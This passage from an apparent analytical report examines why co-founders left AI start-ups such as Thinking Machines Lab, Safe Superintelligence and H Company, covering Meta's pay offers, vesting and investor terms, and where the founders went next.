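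The remaining cause was the lack of products and of a clear business plan, which might frustrate people used to OpenAI's frequent releases. This is plausible for Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, who joined the product side of OpenAI. But some researchers had said they left OpenAI because it made them work on products. Different people can want different things, but an explanation that attributes moves both to wanting product work and to disliking it can't be used to predict who will leave.

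Casado and Wang suggested a reason not on Fortune's list. In Casado's experience, founders used to start companies because they wanted to build companies, whereas many AI founders want to create artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of what people can do. Such a founder may see the company as one of several routes to that goal. Wang thought this was part of what happened with Shazeer, who left Google because it would not let him release products. Character.AI then had to divide scarce chips between its product and longer-term research. On this account, a founder might leave a well-paying neolab for a better place to pursue the same goal.

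Kahn and Goldman also observed that young Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built competitive models, but were not recruiting from the same pool. That suggests a young, small company can build a frontier model. The comparison is loose, though, because Chinese start-ups have large domestic competitors.

### Anthropic as the exception

In the newsletter of 15 January, Heath noted that the number of Anthropic co-founders who had quit was "still zero". Siegler wrote that all the AI research labs seemed to be losing co-founders "except Anthropic". Neither writer explained why Anthropic had kept its co-founders.

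Anthropic is also a spin-off, founded by former OpenAI executives, and its founders have stayed together, so leaving an incumbent to start a company can't be enough to make founders drift apart. OpenAI had lost co-founders including Sutskever and Schulman, and Siegler remarked that Thinking Machines was following its example. But by January 2026 Anthropic had the revenue, computing power and products that Fortune found lacking at neolabs. Its record at that point fits Fortune's explanation and the idea that its founders agreed with one another more equally well. Its early years are a better test of the two explanations because it had much less to offer its founders then.

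### Four claims that need separate evidence

Put together, the commentators' argument about spin-offs contains four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Founders leave spin-offs unusually often.
2. The founders who leave go back to incumbents.
3. They leave because incumbents offer better pay or more computing power, or because the spin-off has no product.
4. Losing them endangers the company.

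To judge how often founders leave, the commentators relied on three companies with a total of 14 co-founders, seven of whom had left. Newcomer's article would add an eighth departure because it mistakenly names Nat Friedman as a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. Hetzner (2024), reporting on the company's launch, names the founders as Sutskever, Gross and Daniel Levy. Friedman ran a venture capital firm, NFDG, with Gross, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the firm had a stake in Safe Superintelligence. Friedman was therefore an investor in the company, which had lost one of its three founders.

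The commentators chose these companies because founders had left them, so the figure of seven out of 14 cannot show how often founders leave neolabs in general. The Journal's sources put the number of neolabs in the dozens, and Leonis Capital later counted 119. Three companies out of 119 is less than 3 per cent, which is surely too low an estimate, since departures from obscure companies seldom make the news and many neolabs are too young to have lost anyone. A proper estimate would require following every founder of every neolab for the same length of time and comparing the result with other start-ups.

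Casado said that a larger fraction of founders was moving than at any time since perhaps the early days of the chip industry, when eight engineers left William Shockley's laboratory together in 1957 to start their own company. His view is some evidence, since he sees many start-ups from the inside, but he gave no figures.

To show where founders go and why, a count of departures has to separate people who rejoined a former employer from those who chose a new one, and people who received a better offer from those who had fallen out with their colleagues or investors. One person can also have several motives. Zoph reportedly wanted more authority, went to a company that could pay more, and took a job closer to products.

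The danger to the company is easier to check, because time has passed. Kahn and Goldman's source, the former OpenAI researcher who suspected Simo of trying to disrupt a competitor's fundraising, assumed that losing founders would put investors off. Siegler expected Thinking Machines to either announce new funding soon to counter the bad publicity or agree to some form of acquihire. Wang said in February that the company would recover and that her firm was more optimistic about it than before. She knew more about its plans than the other two did, but her firm also had a large investment to protect.

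The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later reported that the company was again in talks with investors, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment. Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reported that a third of the team had left and that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at about that valuation. That is less than the $50 billion it had sought before Zoph and Metz resigned, but more than three times the seed-round valuation. It is not known how much higher the valuation would have been if they had stayed. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told the Journal that most neolabs would fail because their models would be only slightly better than the alternatives, which could also happen to a company that kept all its founders.

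## Andrew Tulloch's move to Meta and the terms that might hold a founder

Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave Thinking Machines. He went to Meta in October 2025, three months before Zoph and Metz went to OpenAI. He had earlier turned down a $1.5 billion offer, the largest pay figure in the debate over founder departures, and nobody has disclosed what he later accepted. His departure also started an argument about whether investors should set stricter terms to keep founders from leaving.

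### Meta's offers in 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, first tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab. He made Murati an offer some months before August 2025 and she refused, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). Sutskever had refused a similar offer for Safe Superintelligence. Zuckerberg then approached more than a dozen of Murati's roughly 50 employees.

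Tulloch was Zuckerberg's main target. Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, the new head of Meta's superintelligence lab, messaged him repeatedly. The Journal's sources described a package of about $1 billion, which could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years with top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch said no, and at that point none of his colleagues had left either.

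Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Jin and Hagey that this account was "inaccurate and ridiculous" and that the value of any package depended on the stock rising. He gave no figure of his own. He also said that Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines, which leaves open whether Zuckerberg had once asked about doing so.

Wired reported that other staff also received offers, ranging from $200 million to more than $1 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). Meta replied that it had made offers to only a handful of people. Both that and the Journal's "more than a dozen" can be true, since Zuckerberg could have approached people without offering them a job.

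Some later articles misreported these figures. In April, TNW (2026) wrote that Tulloch had left with a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion, and that Zuckerberg had offered roughly $1 billion for the company. The Journal's report supports neither statement, because the $1 billion it reported was the job offer, and it gave no price for the company. Investors that summer were valuing Thinking Machines at $10 billion before their own investment, so a $1 billion bid would have been hopeless.

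Jin and Hagey attributed the refusals mainly to loyalty. Murati had a reputation at OpenAI for emotional intelligence and a lack of ego, and at Thinking Machines even senior researchers had the plain title "Member of Technical Staff". Murati was evidently pleased with how the episode looked. According to Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*, she used Slack to send her staff a flattering news report about Meta's attempt. But Tulloch left about ten weeks after the Journal's article, and by April 2026 five members of the founding group had gone to Meta, by TNW's count.

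Tulloch had weighed pay against joining a young AI company once before. In February 2016, OpenAI's Greg Brockman tried to recruit him from Facebook (now Meta) and wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. Facebook was paying him $800,000 a year, while OpenAI's standard offer to new recruits was $300,000 including the bonus. He stayed at Facebook and joined OpenAI seven years later, when ChatGPT was already famous. His later moves are hard to explain by money alone, since he may have turned down OpenAI partly over pay but certainly turned down another job that paid an enormous amount.

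### Eleven months back at Meta

The Journal reported on 11 October 2025 that Tulloch had left for Meta. A Thinking Machines spokesperson said he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons", Shah reported for Reuters. Neither the statement nor the early reports explained what had changed since the summer. Meta may have improved its offer, but NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* noted that the terms had not been disclosed.

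Tulloch was a boomerang hire, having spent about eleven years at Meta before he went to OpenAI in 2023. This may have been his second return, since Jin and Hagey write that he worked at Facebook for 18 months, left for graduate school at Cambridge, and then joined the company's AI research group in California. Meta therefore knew his work at least as well as OpenAI knew Zoph's.

Tulloch's departure may have unsettled his colleagues. According to Contrary Research, Zoph has said he contacted Sam Altman about returning to OpenAI as early as October 2025, soon after Tulloch left. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz later held talks with OpenAI and Meta about moving together. The loss of a co-founder probably played some part in their thinking, though the order of events doesn't prove that it caused them to leave.

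Tulloch then left Meta as well. Albergotti (2026) reported the news on 9 September 2026 in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, citing one person briefed on the matter. Tulloch had worked in TBD Lab, the small group at the centre of Zuckerberg's AI plans, and had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant on 8 September. He told colleagues the next day, without saying where he was going, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report.

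The Journal soon reported that he was joining Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed this by 10 September, when his own website still listed him at Meta (TNW, *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*). InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) adds that he will work on model performance and inference (running a trained model to answer users). That would suit a machine learning systems engineer, but the article is weak evidence because it takes this detail from another news site.

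The move to Anthropic would not be a boomerang hire, because Tulloch has not worked there before. He left OpenAI within two years of joining it in 2023, Thinking Machines after less than a year and Meta after about eleven months. OpenAI and Meta had far more money and computing power than Thinking Machines, but neither kept him for long. His record is good evidence that an incumbent can hire a founder away from a neolab, but it gives little reason to think he would have stayed at a richer company.

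### How $1.5 billion compares with a founder's shares

Neither Tulloch's stake in Thinking Machines nor his final pay at Meta is public, so any comparison between them can only be illustrative. The offer the Journal described, at its maximum of $1.5 billion, equals 12.5 per cent of a company worth $12 billion, or 3 per cent of one worth $50 billion. A founder who cared only about money, and was certain the company would reach either value, would need at least the corresponding stake to stay.

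But no founder can be certain that the company will reach that value. If it has an even chance of doing so and otherwise ends up worthless, the break-even stake doubles. Dilution raises the break-even stake further, because each existing holder owns a smaller fraction of the company after it issues new shares to investors. A founder whose holding shrinks by a fifth before any sale or listing needs to start with a stake a quarter larger.

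Vesting matters because a founder who leaves keeps the vested shares. If a quarter of them have vested, leaving costs only the other three-quarters, so the whole stake has to be larger before staying pays as well as going. The calculation is:

break-even stake = pay offered ÷ (company value × chance of success × fraction left after dilution × fraction unvested)

For the $50 billion company, that gives $1.5 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75), or 10 per cent. Adding the assumptions one at a time has this effect:

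| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Break-even stake at $12 billion | Break-even stake at $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success, no dilution, nothing vested | 12.5% | 3% |
| Even chance of success | 25% | 6% |
| Dilution of one-fifth | 31.3% | 7.5% |
| A quarter of the shares already vested | 41.7% | 10% |

At the $12 billion valuation, probably none of the six co-founders, except perhaps Murati, held a large enough stake. The seed investors received about a sixth of the company. If the founders had split the rest equally and left nothing for other staff, each would have had just under 14 per cent, barely above the break-even stake if success were certain and far below the stakes needed if it were not. A founder with a more ordinary 5 per cent, a quarter of it vested, would need the company to reach $100 billion.

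If the Journal's maximum was close to the offer's real value, Tulloch's refusal in the summer made little financial sense unless he expected Thinking Machines to grow enormously. But the maximum probably overstates the offer, because it assumed an extraordinary rise in Meta's shares, and Meta disputed the description altogether. If the offer was worth $500 million, every figure in the table falls by two-thirds, and the last row becomes 13.9 and 3.3 per cent. A founder with 5 per cent could then reasonably stay if a $50 billion valuation seemed within reach. Talks at that valuation became public only in November, after Tulloch had left.

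The calculation also treats a dollar of expected share value as equal to a dollar of pay, but most people don't value them equally. Suppose a founder has $10 million in savings and regards each doubling of wealth as equally valuable, a common assumption in economics. A sure $100 million would raise the founder's wealth elevenfold, to $110 million. Shares with an even chance of success would have to raise it 121-fold to be as attractive, because failure would leave the founder with the original $10 million. They would therefore need to pay $1.2 billion on success, while a founder indifferent to risk would accept $200 million.

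Meta's offers typically combine salary, a large signing bonus and stock that often vests immediately, according to Fortune (2025). Meta's shares are publicly traded, so the offers are close to cash.

### Vesting, repurchase and restarts

Investors have a few ways to make leaving more expensive for founders, and vesting is the oldest. Founders usually buy their shares for a fraction of a cent each when they set up the company, and can vote them from that day. But if a founder leaves, the company can buy back the unvested shares, usually at the original price. It loses this right gradually as the shares vest. On the common four-year schedule, a quarter of the shares vest on the first anniversary and one forty-eighth of the total vests each month after that. A founder who leaves after eight months keeps nothing, and one who leaves after eighteen months keeps 37.5 per cent.

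Many founders now have easier vesting terms. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025), published days after Tulloch's departure, reported that many schedules give founders 25 per cent of their shares upfront and 40 per cent within a year. A founder with 5 per cent of a $12 billion company has a stake worth $600 million on paper. If that founder left after eight months, they would lose all of it under the common schedule but keep at least $150 million under the easier terms. Axios did not know which terms Tulloch had.

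Repurchasing unvested shares also helps the company replace the person who left. If it buys back 4 per cent of its shares for very little, it can offer a similar stake to a successor without diluting anyone. But the founder keeps any vested shares, even while working for a competitor. A contract that took them away from anyone who joined a competitor would probably fail in California because of the state's law on non-competes.

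In a new funding round, investors can require founders to put some vested shares back under the repurchase option as a condition of investing. Suppose a founder has 5 per cent, of which 3 points have vested, and agrees to put 2 of those back for another three years. A founder who left the next day would then forfeit 4 points instead of 2. Founders accept this when they need the round, or when it raises the value of their shares enough to be worth the risk. A gentler method is to grant them new shares on a new vesting schedule, which dilutes everyone else. Thinking Machines might have used either method in the round it was seeking in late 2025, but Tulloch, Zoph and Metz all left before it closed one.

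Vesting has a limited effect against an employer like Meta, which can compensate a founder for the equity lost by leaving. In the $12 billion example, moving the founder from the easier schedule to the common one adds $150 million to the cost of leaving after eight months, but that is only a tenth of the $1.5 billion that Meta reportedly offered. Slower vesting would do more to deter a smaller company, or a founder who was only mildly unhappy.

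Meta's own pay had the same weakness. If a company spread $1.5 billion evenly over six years, someone who left after eleven months would collect about $230 million and give up the rest. Tulloch's terms may have been very different, and may have paid him much of the money at the start. But if he still had a large amount of unvested stock, it did not keep him at Meta.

### Key-person terms and founders' share sales

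In October 2025, Axios proposed slower vesting and suggested that venture investors borrow the key-person clause from their own funds. Pension funds and other institutions often insist on this clause when they invest in a venture firm's fund. If certain named partners leave, the fund must stop making new investments until its backers approve a replacement or decide to wind it down. Axios argued that venture investors constantly say they invest in people more than in ideas, so they too should have a way out when the people leave.

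It is less clear how this would work in a start-up. A fund collects its backers' money gradually, as it finds companies to invest in, so its backers can stop paying. A start-up usually receives the whole round at once, and a neolab may have committed most of it to computing within months, leaving little to give back. The natural solution is for investors to pay in instalments. In a $2 billion round, they might hand over $1 billion at first and the rest a year later if the named founders were still there.

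That clause would protect the investors but penalize the wrong people. A founder who left for Meta would lose nothing under it, while those who stayed would lose half their funding just when they needed to replace a colleague. Other researchers might then leave because the company was short of money. An incumbent could also do far more damage by hiring one named founder than it can now. Vesting is the better tool for keeping people because the loss falls on the person who leaves, while key-person terms are better at limiting an investor's losses after a departure.

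Investors can also restrict founders' secondary sales. They may require the board's consent, cap the amount, or reserve a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its investors buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. A co-sale right lets investors sell some of their own shares alongside the founder. If an investor owns 20 per cent of a company, a founder owns 10 per cent and a buyer wants $30 million of shares, the investor can typically claim two-thirds of the sale, leaving the founder with $10 million instead of $30 million.

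Axios' sources said that Menlo Ventures had begun telling founders in their first talks that it would use its right to sell alongside a founder once its stake was worth ten times what it had paid. Menlo would usually have had this right anyway, so only the advance notice was new. Axios gave no other example of investors becoming stricter.

Founders' early sales can be large. *Founders are getting huge paydays* (Roberts, 2025) reports that $20 million of the $82 million raised by the crypto payments company Mesh went to its founder. Farcaster, a blockchain social network, raised $150 million, and its chief executive took at least $15 million. Roberts reported only on crypto, but thought it "a safe bet" that AI founders were doing the same.

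The investors who spoke to Roberts saw little harm in this. They said many of these founders were already rich, and that they had seen no evidence that an early payout made anyone work less hard. But they were defending deals their own industry makes, and they offered no figures. Their point about effort also doesn't show that founders will stay, since a founder can work hard and still leave for a better job.

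Early cash can push a founder either way. A founder who has already sold some shares has less to lose by leaving, but is also less anxious for a safe income. If share sales have raised the savings of the founder who values each doubling of wealth equally from $10 million to $100 million, a sure $100 million now only doubles that founder's wealth. To match it, staying with an even chance of success has to offer a quadrupling, so the remaining shares need to pay $300 million on success instead of $1.2 billion. A modest sale might therefore help a company keep a founder who still holds a large unvested stake, but a sale of most of the stake would not, because too little would remain to stay for.

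### Why the terms became looser

In August 2026, after Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines, Axios returned to its proposal and reported that investors had not adopted it. The trend had gone the opposite way, with founders gaining more access to early cash through secondary sales. Axios gave no count of deals or contracts, so this is a well-placed reporter's judgement, but it agrees with what Roberts found in crypto.

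Axios also proposed four reasons why AI founders leave more readily than earlier founders did. Many are researchers first and entrepreneurs second. Their companies are building such similar things that moving to a competitor can feel like continuing the same work. Starting an AI company has also become easy enough that many founders haven't been through the years of struggle that might bind them to it. Slower vesting wouldn't address these three reasons, but it could help with the fourth, which is that almost every AI company looks highly lucrative, so the pay founders would forfeit by leaving doesn't hold them very well when another employer can offer a new package.

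The main objection to stricter terms is that founders will take money from someone else. Axios conceded in its original article that such terms might clash with venture capital's "founder friendly" culture. That culture has a commercial basis, because a firm that demands slower vesting may lose the deal when several firms want to invest in the same company. Crypto investors also described competition for founders. Small investors told Roberts that large firms were offering founders generous share sales in order to lead their funding rounds, while someone at one of those large firms blamed general venture firms that had rushed into the market.

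Thinking Machines shows how little power investors had in 2025. They accepted a board on which Murati could outvote everyone else, terms that Garfinkle called a new extreme. A firm that also insisted on a key-person clause would have been bidding against others that asked for much less. The lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, was also in an awkward position to complain about Meta. Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the firm, sits on Meta's board, as Axios noted in October, though there is no evidence that he had any part in hiring Tulloch.

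The objection is weaker for vesting than for the other terms, because vesting also protects founders from one another. When Tulloch left, Murati and the remaining co-founders could not use any shares he had already vested to hire someone else. A chief executive therefore has good reason to want slow vesting for her co-founders, whatever she would accept for herself. But she also has to recruit them, and in 2025 researchers of this standard could choose among several neolabs and incumbents. A company that vested none of their shares until the first anniversary would have been competing with others that vested a quarter on the first day.

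## Safe Superintelligence and H Company

Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence (SSI) for Meta in June 2025, a few months before Tulloch's move. In both cases, Meta hired a founder after failing to buy the company. Verdict grouped Thinking Machines with SSI and the Paris start-up H Company as three examples of one pattern, but H Company's founders left after an internal dispute.

### Gross's move to Meta

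Sutskever announced SSI on 19 June 2024, about a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Gross, who had joined Apple in 2013 when it bought his search start-up, Cue, and had later become an investor. Gross served as chief executive. Hetzner reported that the founders called safe superintelligence their "entire product road map". They used the term to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities without endangering people, and they planned to sell nothing until they had built it.

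Investors put $1 billion into SSI at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, when it had 10 employees. In April 2025 the venture firm Greenoaks led a $2 billion round that included Alphabet and Nvidia, at a $32 billion valuation, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). The valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although SSI had no product, revenue or published research.

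In mid-June 2025, news outlets reported that Meta had tried to buy SSI and that SSI had refused. Meta then made Gross an offer, according to Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors*. At its April valuation, SSI would have cost Meta about $32 billion. Gross's pay at Meta is not public but was presumably a small fraction of that.

Sutskever responded on 3 July in a message to staff and investors, which he also posted on X. He wrote that Gross's time at SSI had been "winding down" and had officially ended on 29 June. *Ilya Sutskever will lead Safe Superintelligence following his CEO's exit* (Zeff, 2025) reported that Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. In response to the takeover rumours, Sutskever said SSI was flattered but wanted to finish its work. "We have the compute, we have the team," he wrote, as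 quoted by TechDefused. He also said the technical staff would continue to report to him, so Gross's departure probably had little effect on the company's research.

The date of Gross's departure led to speculation about his shares. TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross officially departs SSI; Ilya Sutskever takes sole CEO role* (2025) put the departure exactly one year after the company's founding, when the first quarter of a founder's shares vests on the common schedule. He left a year and ten days after the company was publicly announced, so the timing fits roughly, but nobody has published his terms. A hypothetical founder with 5 per cent of a $32 billion company would gain $400 million of vested shares by staying until the first anniversary. If Gross did wait for that date, his vesting schedule delayed his departure by some weeks but did little to keep him after that.

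Alexandr Wang headed Meta's superintelligence lab, so TechDefused overstated Gross's role when it wrote that he would lead the company's advanced AI initiatives. In January 2026 Zuckerberg gave Gross a different job in Meta Compute, the group that builds Meta's data centres, planning its long-term work, including how much capacity Meta would need and which suppliers it would work with. This was a business job, much like his job at SSI, so Meta had not taken one of SSI's main researchers.

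### Safe Superintelligence after Gross

SSI has had no trouble raising money without him. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 27 July that it had made a "substantial investment" in SSI and would give the company access to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of AI systems. SSI expected this to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Neither company disclosed the sum. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese summary of the coverage, cites reports by Bloomberg and the Financial Times that it was $5 billion.

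The total SSI has raised is uncertain. The data firm PitchBook put it at $7 billion before Nvidia's new investment, according to 智东西, but the two rounds reported in the press add up to only $3 billion. Either SSI quietly raised another $4 billion or PitchBook had already counted some of Nvidia's money.

Nvidia's decision to invest is fairly good evidence that SSI was still an attractive investment a year after losing a founder. Nvidia first saw research that SSI had kept secret, which is more than most investors in neolabs have to go on. But it also had a commercial reason to invest. IT之家 reported that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and the deal won Nvidia a customer from a competitor. The deal's valuation isn't public, so outsiders can't compare it with the $32 billion that investors accepted while Gross was still there.

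Sutskever said in July 2025 that SSI had the computing power it needed, and a year later he took ten times as much. He explained, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits Kahn and Goldman's point about chips. But a founder who wants to train a large model may not have to join an incumbent if a chip maker or an investor is willing to pay.

SSI seemed close to releasing its first model in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that the company planned to release one that month, and on 25 August Casado wrote that he had just received access to the year's most important model, which he did not name. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) connected his post to SSI partly because Andreessen Horowitz, where he is a partner, had invested in the company. That investment also gave him a reason to promote it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026)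 reported the rumour the next day. SSI appears not to have released a model by early December. In July, it still had no revenue, and 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer.

Gross's departure has therefore not stopped SSI from raising money, but outsiders cannot tell whether it slowed the work, because the company sells and publishes nothing.

### H Company's five founders

H Company, originally named Holistic AI, builds agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Four of its five founders had worked at Google DeepMind, though Verdict described the founders as a whole that way. The fifth, Charles Kantor, brought the others together. He had studied engineering in France, founded a start-up that used AI to monitor insects, and left a master's degree at Stanford at the end of 2022. In the summer of 2023, when he was about 25, he reached Karl Tuyls, Julien Perolat and Daan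 Wierstra through hours of cold calls, according to Sifted's *Revealed* (2025). Laurent Sifre joined them late that year.

The DeepMind researchers excited investors. Sifre had worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and had managed Arthur Mensch, who later co-founded Mistral, France's best-known AI company. Tuyls and Perolat had worked on DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at the level of human experts. One person with direct knowledge told Sifted that "the money was raised thanks to the team's reputation".

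H Company announced its $220 million seed round in May 2024. The venture firm Accel led the round, and other investors included Amazon, Samsung and the software company UiPath. In *Backing H Company*, Fritjofsson (2024) wrote for Creandum, another investor, that Kantor and Tuyls led the company and that it could become "one of the most important companies of our time". Tuyls, Wierstra and Perolat had left by 23 August. Bloomberg's *Billionaire-Backed French AI Startup H Loses Most Co-Founders Months After Forming* (2024) noted that the company had not yet released a product.

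The stakes below come from the company's founding documents, which Sifted examined, and predate the seed round.

| Founder | Role at H Company | Initial stake | Left | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Kantor | Co-chief executive, then sole chief executive | 27.8% | June 2025 | Not public |
| Laurent Sifre | Chief technology officer | 27.8% | Still there in late 2025 | – |
| Karl Tuyls | Co-chief executive | 27.8% | August 2024 | Meta, then imec |
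| Daan Wierstra | Chief scientist | 14.4% | August 2024 | Not public |
| Julien Perolat | Head of multi-agent research | Not public | August 2024 | Not public |

Tuyls joined an incumbent about six months after leaving H Company. According to Supernova Fest's *Karl Tuyls*, a conference biography, he was due to start as a research director at a leading AI company in February 2025, and the conference listed him at Meta. Before the end of 2025 he moved to imec, a chip research institute in Leuven, as chief technology officer for AI. He had worked at DeepMind before H Company, so neither job was a return to a former employer, although the second took him back to Belgium.

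### Whether investors drove the founders out

H Company blamed "operational differences" for the three departures in 2024 and said that everyone involved agreed with the decision. According to The Decoder, Tuyls told The Information that the founders had had "operational and business disagreements". Neither explanation includes investor control, which Verdict suggested as the cause without giving a source.

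Sifted's reporting on the company's investors makes Verdict's explanation unlikely for 2024. In early 2025, Sifted cited two people close to the business who said that investors received few updates on its development or plans, except those with board seats, such as Philippe Botteri of Accel. The other investors could hardly have controlled the company's direction when they knew so little about its plans, though the few on the board might have.

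The form of the investment also limited investors' power. Leprince-Ringuet (2024) reports in *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H just three months after raising* that up to $120 million of the $220 million was in convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares and normally carry no shareholder vote until then. But founders with enough votes to resist investors can still be divided among themselves. Kantor and Sifre, who stayed, had started with 55.6 per cent of the shares between them, against 42.2 per cent for Tuyls and Wierstra. If votes followed shares, Kantor and Sifre could have outvoted the other two before the seed round, and may still have been able to afterwards. There is no report that it came to a vote.

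The split may also have happened before August. People close to the company told Sifted that the three had not been active for months before they left, and that some employees had never met them. If so, they stopped working there at about the time investors were paying for the team. These sources had reason to play down the loss, but their account fits an early split in a team that Kantor had assembled only the year before.

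Gautier Cloix, who later became chief executive, gave another reason, that the founders who left had wanted to do more theoretical research (Jones, 2025, *After founders flee hot French AI startup, new CEO wants to steady*). Cloix was not running the company in 2024, though he said he had been in touch with its founders and investors for most of its existence. He was also promoting a more commercial strategy when he gave this explanation. The explanation is plausible for Tuyls, at least, who at imec has spoken of wanting to look beyond incremental improvements to language models and has called for more foundational research.

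Investor control better explains Kantor's departure, which Verdict left out of its count. On 13 June 2025 H Company announced that Cloix, who had spent ten years as a director at the data company Palantir in France, would replace him. Kantor had wanted the company to build its own computing infrastructure, at a cost in the billion-euro range, and had reportedly already received funding offers. Sifted's sources said the board refused, partly because the company had already had enough leadership trouble. A spokesperson said Kantor's reasons were his own, but also that the board and the leadership team had been talking to Cloix for months, which shows that the board was using its power over the chief executive.

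Verdict may have mistakenly attributed this 2025 dispute to the three who left in 2024. Extra votes like Murati's at Thinking Machines would have protected Kantor as chief executive, but they would not have reconciled him with Tuyls. Kantor kept his shares and remained "an important shareholder", according to a company statement quoted in *H Company CEO Charles Kantor replaced by former Palantir exec* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2025). The chief operating officer, Mike Benchimol, left within weeks, and Leprince-Ringuet noted that Sifre was by then the only founder still working there.

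### What H Company has released since

In a note seen by Sifted, an investor described the third quarter of 2024 as "challenging" and predicted that Wierstra would be hard to replace. The investor wrote that by the next quarter the company had "digested" the change and no other important employee had left. H Company released a private test version of its first agent, Runner H, in November 2024. That month, when the company had about 50 employees, Kantor told Fortune (2024) of the departures, "This is the past." Another of Sifted's sources, however, said early in 2025 that the technology performed well but that weak leadership had delayed some releases.

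The public could use the agents from June 2025, a week before Kantor left. Under Cloix, the company concentrated on large businesses and on models that operate ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Its customers included the French lottery operator FDJ United. In March 2026 its Holo3 model scored about 79 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of tasks on a real computer desktop. Holo3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did at the time, and cost about a tenth as much to run. Holo4 followed in September, and anyone can download its weights. In *Le Français H Company laisse son IA prendre la main sur l'écran*, Boero (2026) interviewed Cloix in December, while he was still running the company, about agents that use a business's software but stop before placing an order.

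By 2026 H Company had about 90 employees, roughly twice as many as when the three founders left. It is doing much better than the coverage in 2024 suggested, but its ambitions have shrunk. In May 2024 it promised investors artificial general intelligence, and it now sells office automation. It has not announced another funding round, so there is no later valuation to show how investors think the departures affected the company's value.

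### Which departures support Verdict's argument

SSI and H Company began with eight founders between them and have lost five. An incumbent hired one of the five, Gross, directly. Tuyls joined Meta about six months after leaving H Company, and Kantor left after a disagreement with his board. The next jobs of Wierstra and Perolat are not public, so an incumbent may have hired one of them, but Tuyls and H Company both described a disagreement, not a better offer. None of the five is known to have returned to a former employer.

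Incumbents could still have had some influence on the departures from H Company. A well-known researcher who quarrels with a co-founder can leave because another employer will hire them, and Tuyls found a job at Meta within months. A founder with worse prospects might have stayed and compromised. But this would apply to any researcher in demand, whether at a start-up, a university or Google, and it is a much weaker claim than Verdict's argument about pay.

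Sifre's case also fits poorly with Verdict's argument. Slush's 2025 speaker biography, *Laurent Sifre*, lists nine years at DeepMind, so Google knew his work as well as OpenAI knew Zoph's. Yet he stayed at H Company while all four of his co-founders left, and the company had far less money than Thinking Machines or SSI. Levy, who could presumably have found work at any large laboratory, also stayed at SSI when Gross left.

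Both companies also lost founders at a financially convenient time. H Company had closed its seed round three months earlier and, according to the investor's note, had enough cash for more than three years. SSI had raised $2 billion about two months before Gross left. Thinking Machines, by contrast, lost Zoph and Metz while it was trying to raise a round.

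## Zoph's five months at OpenAI and his move to Google

Zoph left OpenAI for the second time in June 2026, five months after he returned, and joined Google in August. Metz left OpenAI for Meta by August. At least two of the three people OpenAI hired from Thinking Machines in January left within eight months. These departures cast doubt on Verdict's assumption that founders who leave start-ups are moving to "more stable incumbents".

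### Head of enterprise sales

About a week after Zoph returned, Simo put him in charge of selling OpenAI's products to businesses, according to a memo that The Information saw and Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's share of business use of AI had nearly halved since 2023 while Anthropic grew quickly, according to Çelebi (2026) in *Barret Zoph to lead OpenAI’s aggressive commercial pivot*. Over the following months, OpenAI promised to drop what it called "side quests" and concentrate on enterprise sales and coding before its planned stock market listing. Field (2026) called the enterprise job significant for that reason in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, a report for The Verge.

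OpenAI made Zoph vice president and general manager of one of its most important businesses, an unusual job for a researcher. He had become known at Google for papers on neural architecture search. In his first period at OpenAI he ran a post-training group whose work included alignment, tool use and evaluation, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026). That experience would help him explain to a bank or an insurer what a model could do, but it had not involved running a sales organisation. Still, the post was senior, and he had reportedly wanted more authority at Thinking Machines.

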